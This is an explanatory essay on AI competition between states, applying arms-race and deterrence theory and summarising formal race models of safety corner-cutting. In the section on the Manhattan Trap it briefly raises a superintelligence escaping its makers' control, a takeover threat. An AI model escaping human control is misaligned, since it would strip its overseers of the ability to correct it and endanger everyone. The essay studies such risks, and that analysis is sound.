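# AI competition, arms races and deterrence

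## What arms races and deterrence are

Commentators often describe the competition between the United States and China over artificial intelligence (AI) as an arms race, and some strategists hope to restrain it with ideas developed for nuclear weapons. An arms race is a competition in which rivals build up military capability mainly in response to each other. Deterrence means trying to dissuade an opponent from an action, either by threatening to retaliate or by making the action unlikely to succeed.

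In the simplest case, two states each fear that the other will gain a decisive advantage from AI, so each speeds up, and then speeds up further in response to the other. This is an arms race only if the states are reacting to each other and not just to customers or scientific opportunity, the capability they want is military, and they are moving faster than either would alone. Threats can restrain them only if each state can see what its rival is doing, can hurt or block its rival, and can convince its rival beforehand that the threat is real.

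Some participants imagine an unusually large prize. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all of them. Intelligence recursion is AI systems doing AI research and development without human researchers, with each generation building the next. It might turn a lead of months into a much larger one. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others.

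It is uncertain whether superintelligence would provide such a lead. An essay from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, raises the possibility of a "wonder weapon" that could override cyber defences and disable an enemy's command systems. The essay also cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that broadly useful technologies, such as electricity, take years or decades to spread, and that a state's ability to absorb them often matters more than its ability to invent them. Governments have to decide how fast to develop AI before anyone knows which view is right, so their beliefs alone can start a race.

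### Telling an arms race from other competition

A technology race is a competition to reach a technical capability first, whether or not it is a weapon. Ordinary military modernisation replaces ageing equipment regardless of what a rival does. For example, a navy that replaces thirty-year-old submarines with quieter ones because the hulls are worn out would do so even if its main rival made no changes. Three tests help to tell these cases apart: whether each side is reacting to its rival, whether the purpose is military, and whether the pace is faster than each side would choose alone.

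A state is most clearly reacting to another when it defines its needs as a proportion of the other's forces. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis gives the example of the London naval conference of 1930, where Japan wanted 70 per cent of the American strength in heavy cruisers and the United States would grant only 60. The Japanese spokesman argued that the ten-point difference would make an American attack possible.

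Military purpose is harder to establish when a project also has commercial value. Jervis notes that states have long worried more about a rival's new railway when it had no commercial value, because only a military reason could then explain it. An AI data centre has obvious commercial value, so a rival can infer little from the building and has to look at procurement, doctrine and who uses the models.

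The test of pace compares how fast a state moves with how fast it would have moved without its rival, which nobody can observe. Crash programmes are the best evidence of a rival's effect, because a state that pays for duplicate efforts, or accepts risks it would normally refuse, is probably hurrying because of a rival. In AI, that rival may be another company in the same city.

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that scholars tend to reject "arms race" as a label for AI competition as a whole. Their main reason is that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, not a particular weapon. Many prefer "technology race", and some compare AI with the American and Soviet Space Race, in which prestige drove much of the effort. They accept, however, that a technology race in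 AI could include an arms race in its military applications.

### The security dilemma

Two states that would both prefer to be left in peace can still end up racing. Jervis explains this with the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and provoke a response. States can seldom protect themselves in ways as harmless to others as putting bars on a window. Before 1914, Britain needed a navy that could keep its shipping lanes open, and any such navy could also cut Germany off from its trade and colonies. When Germany built a fleet, the British Foreign Secretary, Edward Grey, thought that only Britain was threatened, because German naval superiority would expose it to conquest, while "no naval victory could bring us any nearer to Berlin". Jervis calls the British position half correct, because the German fleet was an anti-British instrument,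 but the British often overlooked what their own fleet could do to Germany.

Jervis describes the choice as a game in which each state either holds back or builds. In the version he takes from Rousseau's story of the stag hunt, both states like mutual restraint best, and the worst outcome for either is to hold back alone. A state's best choice therefore depends on how far it can trust the other to hold back. Suppose, for illustration, that mutual restraint is worth 4 to a state, building alone 3, mutual building 2 and holding back alone 1. If *p* is the probability that the other side holds back, restraint brings 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average and building brings 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint is the better bet whenever *p* is above one half. If holding back alone is ruinous, worth −10 instead of 1, the threshold rises to 12/13, or about 92 per cent. The threshold rises because misplaced trust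 does more harm, even though neither state has become greedier or more suspicious.

The American argument over the hydrogen bomb was largely about how dangerous it would be to fall behind. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead. Advocates replied, in words that Jervis quotes, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." Belief in a decisive strategic advantage raises the same fear about AI. A government that expects the loser to lose everything will want to be nearly certain that its rival will slow down too before it slows down itself.

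Cooperation is harder in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each state would rather exploit the other's restraint than match it. In a single round, building is the only rational choice, and restraint becomes possible only if the game goes on indefinitely. Formal models of AI races start from games of this family. Officials can also miss the cooperative outcome because they leave it out of their analysis. In 1903 W. G. Nicholson, advising Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence on railways near the Persian-Afghan frontier, compared the cases in which Britain built alone, Russia built alone, and both built. He favoured building but, as Jervis points out, left out the case in which neither country built.

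### When firmness provokes and when weakness invites

Once a rival has started to arm, a government must choose between standing firm and offering reassurance, and either can backfire. Jervis described both mistakes in a 1976 book, and MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching note *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* compares them.

In the spiral model the mistake is punishment. A state threatens or penalises its rival in the belief that this will improve the rival's behaviour. The rival, frightened or angry, hardens instead. The first state concludes that it was too lenient and punishes again, and two countries with minor differences can work their way up to war. In the deterrence model the mistake is appeasement. A state makes a concession to buy goodwill, the rival decides that threats pay and makes further demands, and when the appeaser at last means to fight, the rival does not believe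 it. (The name misleads a little. The deterrence model is an account of how wars start through weakness, not a general theory of deterrence.)

Spirals get worse when leaders who know their own intentions are peaceful assume the other side knows it too, because they then take its alarm as proof of bad faith. Jervis's example is US Secretary of State Dean Acheson, who implied that Soviet fear of NATO would be a sign of guilt. Acheson told senators in 1949 that any nation which thought the NATO treaty was directed against it should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when no man pursues.

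Both models fit some historical cases. British leaders in the 1930s had come to see the First World War as an avoidable mistake, and they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances. *War and Misperception* (Jervis 1988) concludes that overestimates and underestimates of hostility have both led to war. Jervis argues that the appeasers misread Hitler completely and that their opponents failed to see that only war would stop him. He adds that historians, even with the records, still cannot be sure whether Britain judged German intentions correctly before 1914. Confidence about which model fits a rival today is therefore hard to justify.

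According to the MIT note, firmness is safest against a state that knows its own aims are aggressive, because such a state will read any concession as weakness. Concessions are less risky when the other side's claims are legitimate, or when it is weak and so less likely to think its threats extracted them. They are most dangerous when gains are cumulative, so that each one makes the next easier to take. An AI lead that compounded through intelligence recursion would be cumulative in this sense, which is a strong argument for firmness but would also give the rival a strong reason to panic in response to it.

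A second MIT OpenCourseWare handout uses the term "spiral" only for conflicts fed by misperception, and treats separately the tragic ones that arise from real competition for security. The distinction matters because better information can correct a misperception, but it helps much less when two governments understand each other well and still cannot both be safe.

### Offence, defence and the problem of telling them apart

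According to Jervis, the severity of the security dilemma depends on two variables. The first is the offence-defence balance, which is how much easier or harder it is to attack successfully than to defend. The second is differentiation, which is whether a rival can tell defensive arms from offensive ones.

The balance between attack and defence depends partly on what each costs. Suppose a state can offset every dollar of attacking force with 60 cents of defence. A build-up of $100 million then draws a reply of $60 million, which draws one of $36 million, and so on, until total spending levels off at $250 million. If the reply instead costs $1.20 for each dollar, every round is bigger than the last and spending keeps growing. The balance also depends on whether a state does better to strike first with the forces it has or wait to be attacked, which governs whether a crisis turns into a war.

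Beliefs about the balance between offense and defense can be badly wrong. Europe's general staffs had learned from Bismarck's short, easy victories that the attacker wins, so in 1914 each side hurried to move first. Trenches and machine guns then gave the defender an overwhelming advantage. If the governments had known this, Jervis writes, they would have rushed for their own trenches rather than the enemy's territory.

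As for differentiation, the Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga held that it all depends on which end of the weapon one is looking at. Jervis grants that no sharp line exists but thinks many cases clear enough. Forts and fixed guns cannot occupy a neighbour's land. Russia's broad railway gauge hampered any army crossing the border, Russia's own included. Where such differences are visible, peaceful states can recognise one another, they get warning when somebody starts to buy offensive weapons, and they have an obvious thing to ban. Jervis combines the two variables into four worlds:

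| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states arm and act like aggressors. Europe before 1914 came close, given what leaders believed. | The security dilemma persists, but states can be secure together. Most of history fits here. |
| **Offensive and defensive arms look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression can still succeed. States get some warning. | Doubly stable. Aggressors reveal themselves by what they buy. |

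AI appears to belong in the upper row, at least for now, because the same chips and often the same models serve commerce, defence and attack. It is much less clear which column AI belongs in.

### What makes a threat work

The economist Thomas Schelling based his theory of nuclear strategy on the observation that a state can use force to hurt as well as to conquer, and that the harm it could still inflict gives it bargaining power. The political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished two kinds of deterrence. Deterrence by punishment means threatening a penalty for an act, as a bank does when it prosecutes robbers. Deterrence by denial means making the act unlikely to succeed, as a bank does when it installs a time-locked vault.

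A simple inequality shows where each of them bears. A rival will act if

*sG* − *qC* > *V*

where *G* is what it would gain from success, *s* the chance of success, *C* the cost of the threatened punishment, *q* the chance that the punishment will follow, and *V* what it expects if it does nothing. Denial lowers *s*. Punishment works through *C* and *q*. All five quantities are the rival's own estimates, and, as Jervis argued in *Deterrence and Perception*, deterrence can misfire when the two sides hold different beliefs about the harm or about its likelihood.

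The usual conditions for deterrence follow from this. The threatening state needs capability, because otherwise *C* is small. It also needs credibility, because otherwise *q* is small. A threat to start a ruinous war over a minor issue, for example, is not credible. The state must communicate the threat so that its rival knows which actions would trigger it. Punishment also requires attribution, which means being confident enough about who carried out an attack to act on it.

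A threat also needs an observable trigger. The Modern War Institute essay gives the example of a secret Soviet nuclear test. Paper filters on British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive traces of the test, but some senior officials in Washington still did not want to believe it had happened. The essay predicts that there will be no equivalent of those filters for the first superintelligence.

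Schelling also stressed that a threat has to come with a promise not to punish the rival if it desists. Without that promise, *V* falls and the rival may as well go ahead. Khrushchev seems to have understood this in 1962. When he signalled that he would withdraw Soviet missiles from Cuba, he also assured Kennedy that the Soviet Union knew it could not successfully attack the United States, which removed a reason for an American first strike.

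Strategists tend to neglect *V*, though it may be where deterrence is weakest. Jervis argues that Japan's leaders did not need to expect victory to attack the United States in 1941, because the alternative was to give up their domination of China, which they equated with national ruin. A state that sees inaction as slow defeat will accept terrible odds. Leaders who believed that a rival was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage would think in much the same way.

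### Second-strike forces and mutual assured destruction

*The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) attacked the assumption, held by many people in the 1950s, that nuclear weapons deterred war merely by existing. The core claim of Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the American research institute RAND, was that deterrence between the superpowers was "delicate" and would take urgent and continuing effort to maintain, as The Defense Post (2024) summarises it. Deterrence depends on the force that would survive a surprise attack. Bombers parked in rows on known airfields may look formidable but deter very little, since an enemy who strikes first could destroy most of them on the ground.

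Nuclear deterrence therefore rests on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Mutual assured destruction (MAD) exists when each of two rivals can destroy the other even after being struck first. Writers who accepted Wohlstetter's premise disagreed about what followed from it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* argued that American strength had to be "overwhelming — not marginal". Jervis, by contrast, argued that if survival is what matters, neither side needs to match the other's every purchase, because a state can protect its retaliatory force for much less than an opponent must spend to threaten it, and both sides can have such a force at once. He put the cost of deterring a direct attack on the United States at under one per cent of national product.

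Missiles on submarines came closest to his ideal. Submarines are hard to find, so one side's submarine missiles are of little use against the other side's submarines. Each state can therefore decide the size of its fleet without counting the other's, and a build-up by one would give the other no reason to match it.

Critics raised two objections that Jervis took seriously. Third countries might see a smaller arsenal as a loss of nerve, and a state with more weapons might use them a few at a time, wearing down its opponent's forces while daring it to escalate. Jervis answered that both dangers depended on what leaders believed, and that American officials could weaken those beliefs by insisting that extra warheads brought no advantage and that no nuclear war would stay limited. This answer relies heavily on official statements to change leaders' beliefs. It also implies that MAD depends partly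 on a shared understanding, not only on weapons.

### Crisis stability, arms-race stability and the ABM Treaty

Strategists use "stability" in two senses. Crisis stability means that neither side would gain by striking first in a crisis. Arms-race stability means that neither side has a strong incentive to build more weapons in peacetime. In *Military Power and the Causes of War*, Van Evera argues that the risk of war grows with the advantage of moving first. He distinguishes opportunistic states, which strike because they can win by doing so, from frightened states, which strike because they expect to be attacked. His examples of frightened states include Israel when it attacked Egypt in 1967. An attack of this kind is pre-emptive, meaning that it responds to an attack thought to be imminent. A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later.

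Small technical changes can upset crisis stability. If every missile carries one warhead and an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying a silo, a first strike uses up more missiles than it destroys. If each missile instead carries ten accurate warheads, one missile can destroy five of the enemy's, so both sides have a reason to fire first.

Defences can have the same effect, and the standard example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and accepted tight limits on systems for shooting down incoming missiles. Such systems kill nobody, but they can protect an attacker from retaliation. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads and a surprise attack would destroy 900 of the victim's. Without defences, the remaining 100 would all reach the attacker, which is enough to deter the attack. If the attacker had interceptors that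 could stop 100 warheads, they would block the entire retaliation, even though they would be nearly useless against a full salvo of 1,000.

A missile shield over cities therefore looks to the other side like part of a plan to strike first. The natural responses are to build more missiles, which feeds the arms race, or to plan on firing early, which undermines crisis stability. Jervis calls this a reversal of common sense, because under mutual deterrence it is offensive weapons that protect a population. This is why some arms controllers opposed interceptors around cities but welcomed them around missile fields, where they protected the means of retaliation and left the population exposed.

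The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. The case against the treaty was serious. Few governments are content to rely only on an enemy's prudence to keep their citizens alive, and missile defences might stop an accidental launch or an attack by a ruler whom threats don't deter. A state that is sure of its own good intentions will also find it hard to see why anyone should fear its defences.

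Even a stable nuclear balance leaves considerable room for conflict. If both sides are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, each can provoke or fight the other at lower levels with less fear of the consequences. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox. Jervis similarly concedes that violence below the nuclear threshold would remain a problem even in the safest of his four worlds. The paradox has a limit, because a small clash can move up the escalation ladder, an ordered list of increasingly severe actions that rivals might take against each other. The fear of losing control as a clash escalates helps deter both sides. Theft of secrets, cyber intrusion and sabotage are on the lower rungs, as is the threat behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed form of deterrence in which states expect rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance.

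## How a race can start and feed itself

Decades before political scientists described the spiral model, Lewis Fry Richardson wrote equations for a similar process. Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served with an ambulance unit in the First World War, wanted to work out how mutual fear could lead two countries to keep arming. Later theorists, with AI in mind, have added a prize for finishing first and a risk that haste will cause a disaster for everyone. They disagree about whether rivals must race, mostly because they make different assumptions about how states rank defeat against catastrophe and what rivals know about each other.

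### Richardson's equations

Richardson wrote one equation for each country:

*dx/dt* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

*dy/dt* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The letters *x* and *y* stand for the two countries' levels of arms, and *dx/dt* is the rate at which the first country's level changes. The term *ky* means that the first country builds faster the more arms its rival has, and *k* measures how strongly it reacts. The term −*ax*, which Richardson called fatigue, slows the build-up. Arms cost money, so a country that already has many finds it harder to add more. The constant *g* is grievance, the part of the build-up that would happen even if the rival had no weapons. The other equation has the same form, with the two countries' roles swapped.

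Suppose the two countries are alike, with *k* = 0.5, *a* = 1 and *g* = 1. Grievance starts both arming, and each then reacts to the other. Because the brake grows faster than the reaction, both settle where 0.5*x* − *x* + 1 = 0, which gives *x* = *y* = 2. If they had ignored each other, they would have stopped at 1, so mutual fear doubles their arsenals but doesn't cause a runaway race.

If *k* rises to 1.2 and nothing else changes, the growth rate becomes 1.2*x* − *x* + 1, or 0.2*x* + 1. This is positive at every level of arms, so neither country ever stops building arms. Starting from zero, each has about 9 units of arms after 5 units of time, 32 after 10 and 268 after 20.

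In general, growth runs away when *kl* is greater than *ab*, meaning that the product of the two reactions exceeds the product of the two brakes. Grievance is not part of this condition. Two contented countries, with *g* = *h* = −1 and *k* still 1.2, would disarm if each started below a level of 5 but race if each started above it. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* connect this case with Richardson's remark that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions is really defensiveness. The case is a numerical example of the security dilemma. It also suggests that settling a political quarrel may not be enough to stop a race once both arsenals are large.

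Smith (2020) points out in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* that three countries can be unstable together even when every pair of them is stable. For example, if each country's reaction to a rival's arms is *k* = 0.6 and the brake is *a* = 1, two countries settle down. Adding a third doubles the arms that each country is reacting to, so the combined reaction rises to 1.2 and exceeds the brake.

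Richardson tested his equations on the years before 1914. The combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. When he plotted the yearly increase against the total, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line, as they should in a runaway race, though there were only four of them. Smith adds that pressures inside each country, such as a powerful arms industry, could equally cause this kind of growth, as could both sides responding to a third party. Most surveys of later statistical work have found little evidence of stable equations of Richardson's type. India and Pakistan fitted better than most between 1962 and 1997, but the relationship seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

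Richardson called his equations a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The governments in his model never look ahead, bargain, or decide that one more weapon would be useless. The model has no finish line and does not distinguish better weapons from more weapons. It omits customers, who pay for much of AI development, and it does not easily fit a technology that speeds up its own improvement. Smith reports Brito and Intriligator's argument that military technologies with increasing returns undermine Richardson's approach, because rivals could then settle at any of several levels of arms, and arms control might move them from a high level to a low one. For AI, the most important omission is the possibility that an arsenal harms the country that builds it.

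### Racing to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that danger with a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

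A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity and ranges from 0, when the team does not care who wins, to 1, when it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number *μ* measures how much capability matters. If *μ* is large, the teams' capabilities usually differ widely, so cutting corners rarely changes who wins.

A team that trims its precautions a little gains some chance of overtaking a rival, but it also takes on more risk in the cases where it would have won anyway. In equilibrium these effects balance, and no team can do better by changing its own safety level alone. Where the balance falls depends on what the teams know:

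- If no team knows any capability, even its own, all of them choose the safety level *μ*/(*en*), or complete safety where that fraction is above 1. More teams lower it, because a team that will probably lose has less to lose by gambling. More enmity lowers it, because beating a rival is then worth more.
- If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Strong teams can afford to be careful, while weak ones gamble.
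- If every team knows every capability, the winner's safety depends on the gap *Δ* between the top two teams, and equals *Δ*/*e* up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter rival (*e* = 1) chooses a safety level of 0.3 and so accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

Averaging over all the capabilities that teams might have gives the overall chance of disaster. The formulas produce these figures when *μ* = 2:

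| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 19% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 23% | 42% | 67% |

Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that information can make a race more dangerous. A team that does not know where it stands cannot tell whether cutting corners would win the race or only add risk to a race it would have won anyway. Once it learns that it is weak, or that a rival is right behind it, it has a much clearer reason to cut corners.

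These patterns have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, extra teams make the race safer, because only weak teams take big risks and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals. With *μ* = 10 and full enmity, the chance of disaster falls from 1.3 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five. When enmity and *μ* are both low, publishing every team's capability can be safer than letting each team know only its own. For two teams with *e* and *μ* both at 0.5, it lowers the risk from 78 to 67 per cent. Of the findings about information, only the one that complete ignorance is safest always holds, and real laboratories seldom know nothing about their own capability.

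The teams in this model also choose only once. In *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts objected that the model leaves out how teams would adapt over time and how rewards and punishments might change their behaviour.

### What rivals know about each other

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. Two states face a similar trade-off between safety and performance, but a state's chance of winning depends on its lead in performance and on a number *m*, which the paper calls decisiveness. A lead of 0.5 wins 62 per cent of the time if *m* is 1 and more than 99 per cent if *m* is 10. Decisiveness is separate from the size of the prize, so a race for an enormous prize could still be largely a matter of luck.

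More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety does more to raise the chance of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. When rivals learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and relax, or find that they are close and cut corners on safety. If luck plays a large part, cutting corners gives little advantage and the relaxing effect is stronger, so public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge. If small leads settle the race, public knowledge can be more dangerous. In one example with high enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the change from safer to more dangerous came at *m* = 6.

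They illustrated this with two Cold War cases. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build missiles of its own. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. On their reading, an unproven Soviet lead provoked a build-up that a proven one might have discouraged. Sputnik publicly demonstrated Soviet ability and still provoked a race, which they attribute to the two countries being close in satellite technology. These cases fit the model, but much of the fit depends on deciding afterwards whether a gap was large or small. It is also hard to believe that the United States would have given up on missiles if the Soviet lead had been real.

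The atomic bomb is their main example of rising decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates were good enough for American officials to forecast when a bomb would be ready, and by 1944 the Manhattan Project was costing 0.4 per cent of US national income. The United States had also entered the war by then, so better physics cannot explain all of the increase in spending. The project also shows that a race can start with only one serious competitor. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

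*Safety Not Guaranteed* found that when competitors are only moderately hostile, or a laggard is not very capable, the laggard will not deploy a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

The most important recent change to this picture comes from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which models rivals that can respond to each other as they go. In the model, two AI firms can each choose any speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability is at or below the level safety research has reached. Above that level, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any time, and the risk grows with the gap. Pausing does not remove this risk until safety research catches up, because the dangerous capability still exists.

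When the risk is low, the only equilibrium of the main type studied is for both firms to race. When the risk is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium and firms pace themselves, meaning that tied firms advance only as fast as safety research does. At intermediate levels, firms may race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other. Faster safety research and more patient firms make pacing easier to sustain, but the racing equilibrium does not disappear even if safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can.

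As a simplified example of the trade-off, suppose that both firms' profits grow by 10 per cent a year when both advance at full speed, and that safety research moves at 60 per cent of full speed. Racing then adds about 4 percentage points of growth a year compared with pacing. Both firms are better off pacing together once the risk of disaster from racing exceeds roughly 4 per cent a year, even if they care only about profit. Each may still be tempted to pull ahead while the other holds back, but the rival can see the move and speed up too, which limits the temptation.

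Secrecy weakens that response. A firm that builds capabilities internally and delays revealing them can gain a larger lead before its rival reacts, and Fudenberg and Koh found that longer delays make restraint harder to sustain. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance is safer, but in their race everyone chooses once, so learning about a rival mainly tells a team how much it could gain by taking risks. When rivals can keep responding, the same knowledge lets each catch the other cheating. The case for transparency about AI capabilities is therefore much stronger if rivals have some restraint to protect than if they are already racing as fast as they can. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about firms, but think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

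### The same choice at three levels of risk

A simple game with illustrative numbers shows how much depends on the level of risk. Two states each decide whether to race or hold back. A sole winner gets 100 and the loser gets 0, while each gets 60 if both hold back. In a catastrophe, each loses 100. If both race, the probability of catastrophe is *p*, and otherwise each is equally likely to win. If only one races, it has less pressure to cut corners, so the probability of catastrophe is *p*/2, and otherwise the racer wins.

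A state that races alone can therefore expect 100(1 − *p*/2) − 100(*p*/2), which comes to 100 − 100*p*. Its average payoff in each case is as follows:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 60 | −50*p* |
| **Race** | 100 − 100*p* | 50 − 150*p* |

If the rival holds back, racing is better as long as 100 − 100*p* is more than 60, which means *p* below 0.4. If the rival races, racing is better as long as 50 − 150*p* is more than −50*p*, which means *p* below 0.5. These two thresholds divide the game into three:

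| | *p* = 0.2 | *p* = 0.45 | *p* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Race alone | 80 | 55 | 30 |
| Both race | 20 | −17.5 | −55 |
| Hold back alone | −10 | −22.5 | −35 |
| Type of game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Restraint always best |

Below 0.4, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Between 0.4 and 0.5, it is better only if the rival races too. Above 0.5, each side should hold back even if the other races.

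In the stag hunt, small changes in risk greatly change how much trust a state needs. Restraint is the better choice when the probability that the rival will hold back exceeds 5 − 10*p*. A state must be 90 per cent sure of its rival if *p* is 0.41, but only 50 per cent sure if *p* is 0.45.

The thresholds fall as catastrophe gets worse relative to the value of winning. If the loss from catastrophe were 1,000 instead of 100, the prisoner's dilemma would end at a risk of about 7 per cent, and restraint would always be best above about 9 per cent. Someone who thinks that human extinction is vastly worse than victory is good can therefore reject the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the race without believing that catastrophe is likely.

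### Do states have to race?

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) formalizes the claim that they do. It models a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. If alignment work (making AI systems act as their developers intend) slows capability growth, any state that pauses alone becomes less secure, so each cuts alignment work to the minimum. This conclusion follows from the model, but the security equation includes no loss from an AI catastrophe. That is equivalent to setting *p* to zero in the illustrative game, so the model cannot show that states would race if they took the danger seriously.

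*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) makes a stronger argument that does include the danger. Tan studies when each of two rivals would deploy AGI if the winner takes nearly everything and a disaster ruins both. The harm from a disaster is the same for the state that deploys first and the state that waits, so it cancels out when a state compares the two and does not deter deployment, however large it is. Tan calls the range of cases in which states deploy despite a negative expected value the "suicide region", and finds that it widens as the potential catastrophe gets worse. He also expects smaller disasters to have little effect, because they would leave the prize for winning intact.

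In the illustrative game, the expected loss from catastrophe cancels out only if catastrophe is equally likely whether one state races or both do. Suppose this probability is *p*. If the rival races, holding back now brings −100*p*, and racing brings 50(1 − *p*) − 100*p*. Both payoffs include the same expected loss of 100*p*, so racing is better unless catastrophe is certain. The loss did not cancel in the original game because a second racer made catastrophe more likely. The argument is therefore strongest if one reckless developer is enough to ruin everyone and a second adds little risk, and weaker if competition itself leads developers to skip precautions.

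Even with full cancellation, a state would still have to decide whether to race when its rival was holding back. Racing alone would bring 100 − 200*p*, which is worse than 60 whenever *p* is above 0.2. Tan largely accepts this distinction when he contrasts his model with *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon. By his summary, the study found that cooperation can be stable when the cost of misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. It models states that have not yet begun to race, while he models states that take their rival's acceleration for granted. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also concludes that adding cumulative existential risks to such games could create conditions for cooperation.

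Tan proposes two remedies, making developers liable for unsafe deployment and making the winner share the prize. In the original game, if the winner had to give 40 of its 100 to the loser, racing against a rival that held back would yield 60 − 80*p*, so neither side would be tempted to race alone at any risk above zero. Both remedies are hard to enforce, because a state with a decisive strategic advantage could break its promise to share, and no court could make it pay damages.

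*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) works out how bad a catastrophe must look before a moratorium on superintelligence is in a state's own interest. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. In its model, a state that races accepts a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins. The paper distinguishes four "worlds". In preemption both states race, and in safe harmony both pause. In trust, each state will pause if it expects the other to. In subversion, the leader pauses but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

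Their formulas give thresholds for two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race. At the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty modelled, pausing together becomes stable when the harm from a catastrophe is about 1.6 times the value of winning. Pausing while the other state races makes sense only when the harm is more than about 8.9 times that value. At the higher level of uncertainty, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state has less reason to sacrifice safety for a lead that may not bring victory.

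The model favors a moratorium in one respect, because a state that "pauses" can still win superintelligence, only more slowly and without risk. In a real pause, a state might lose the prize or still face some danger. Roussel and colleagues also describe their model as an advance because it allows the harm from a catastrophe to exceed the value of winning. But increasing that harm has the same effect on states' preferences as lowering enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model, since both make defeat look better compared with disaster. The moratorium result depends more on how bad governments believe defeat would be compared with disaster than on the new mathematics.

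### Does the case for racing defeat itself?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the reasons given for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. The case for racing depends on two assumptions: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, understand this, and care above all about survival. The paper accepts both for the sake of argument and identifies three dangers that follow from them.

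A rival that understood the stakes would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack it. The rival might hold back if it could steal the research or thought it could win the race, but then the leader would not have a comfortable lead. An AI able to defeat every army would also be a mortal threat to its makers if it escaped their control, and the sudden leap in capability needed for such a military advantage would leave little time to develop safeguards. The few people in charge of the AI would have the same overwhelming power over their own country, so an American victory might end the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect.

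If both states see these dangers, each should prefer mutual restraint to winning. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. In their example, a state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. That threshold is very low, but Katzke and Futerman chose the payoffs to show the structure of the problem and did not derive them from evidence.

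But they also give an example that favours building. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, and it regards either Chinese dominance or a Chinese loss of control as no better than extinction. It will then build, because 10 per cent is less than 20. They reply that the 20 per cent is not fixed. If an agreement that each side could check reduced it to below 10 per cent, the same reasoning would favour restraint.

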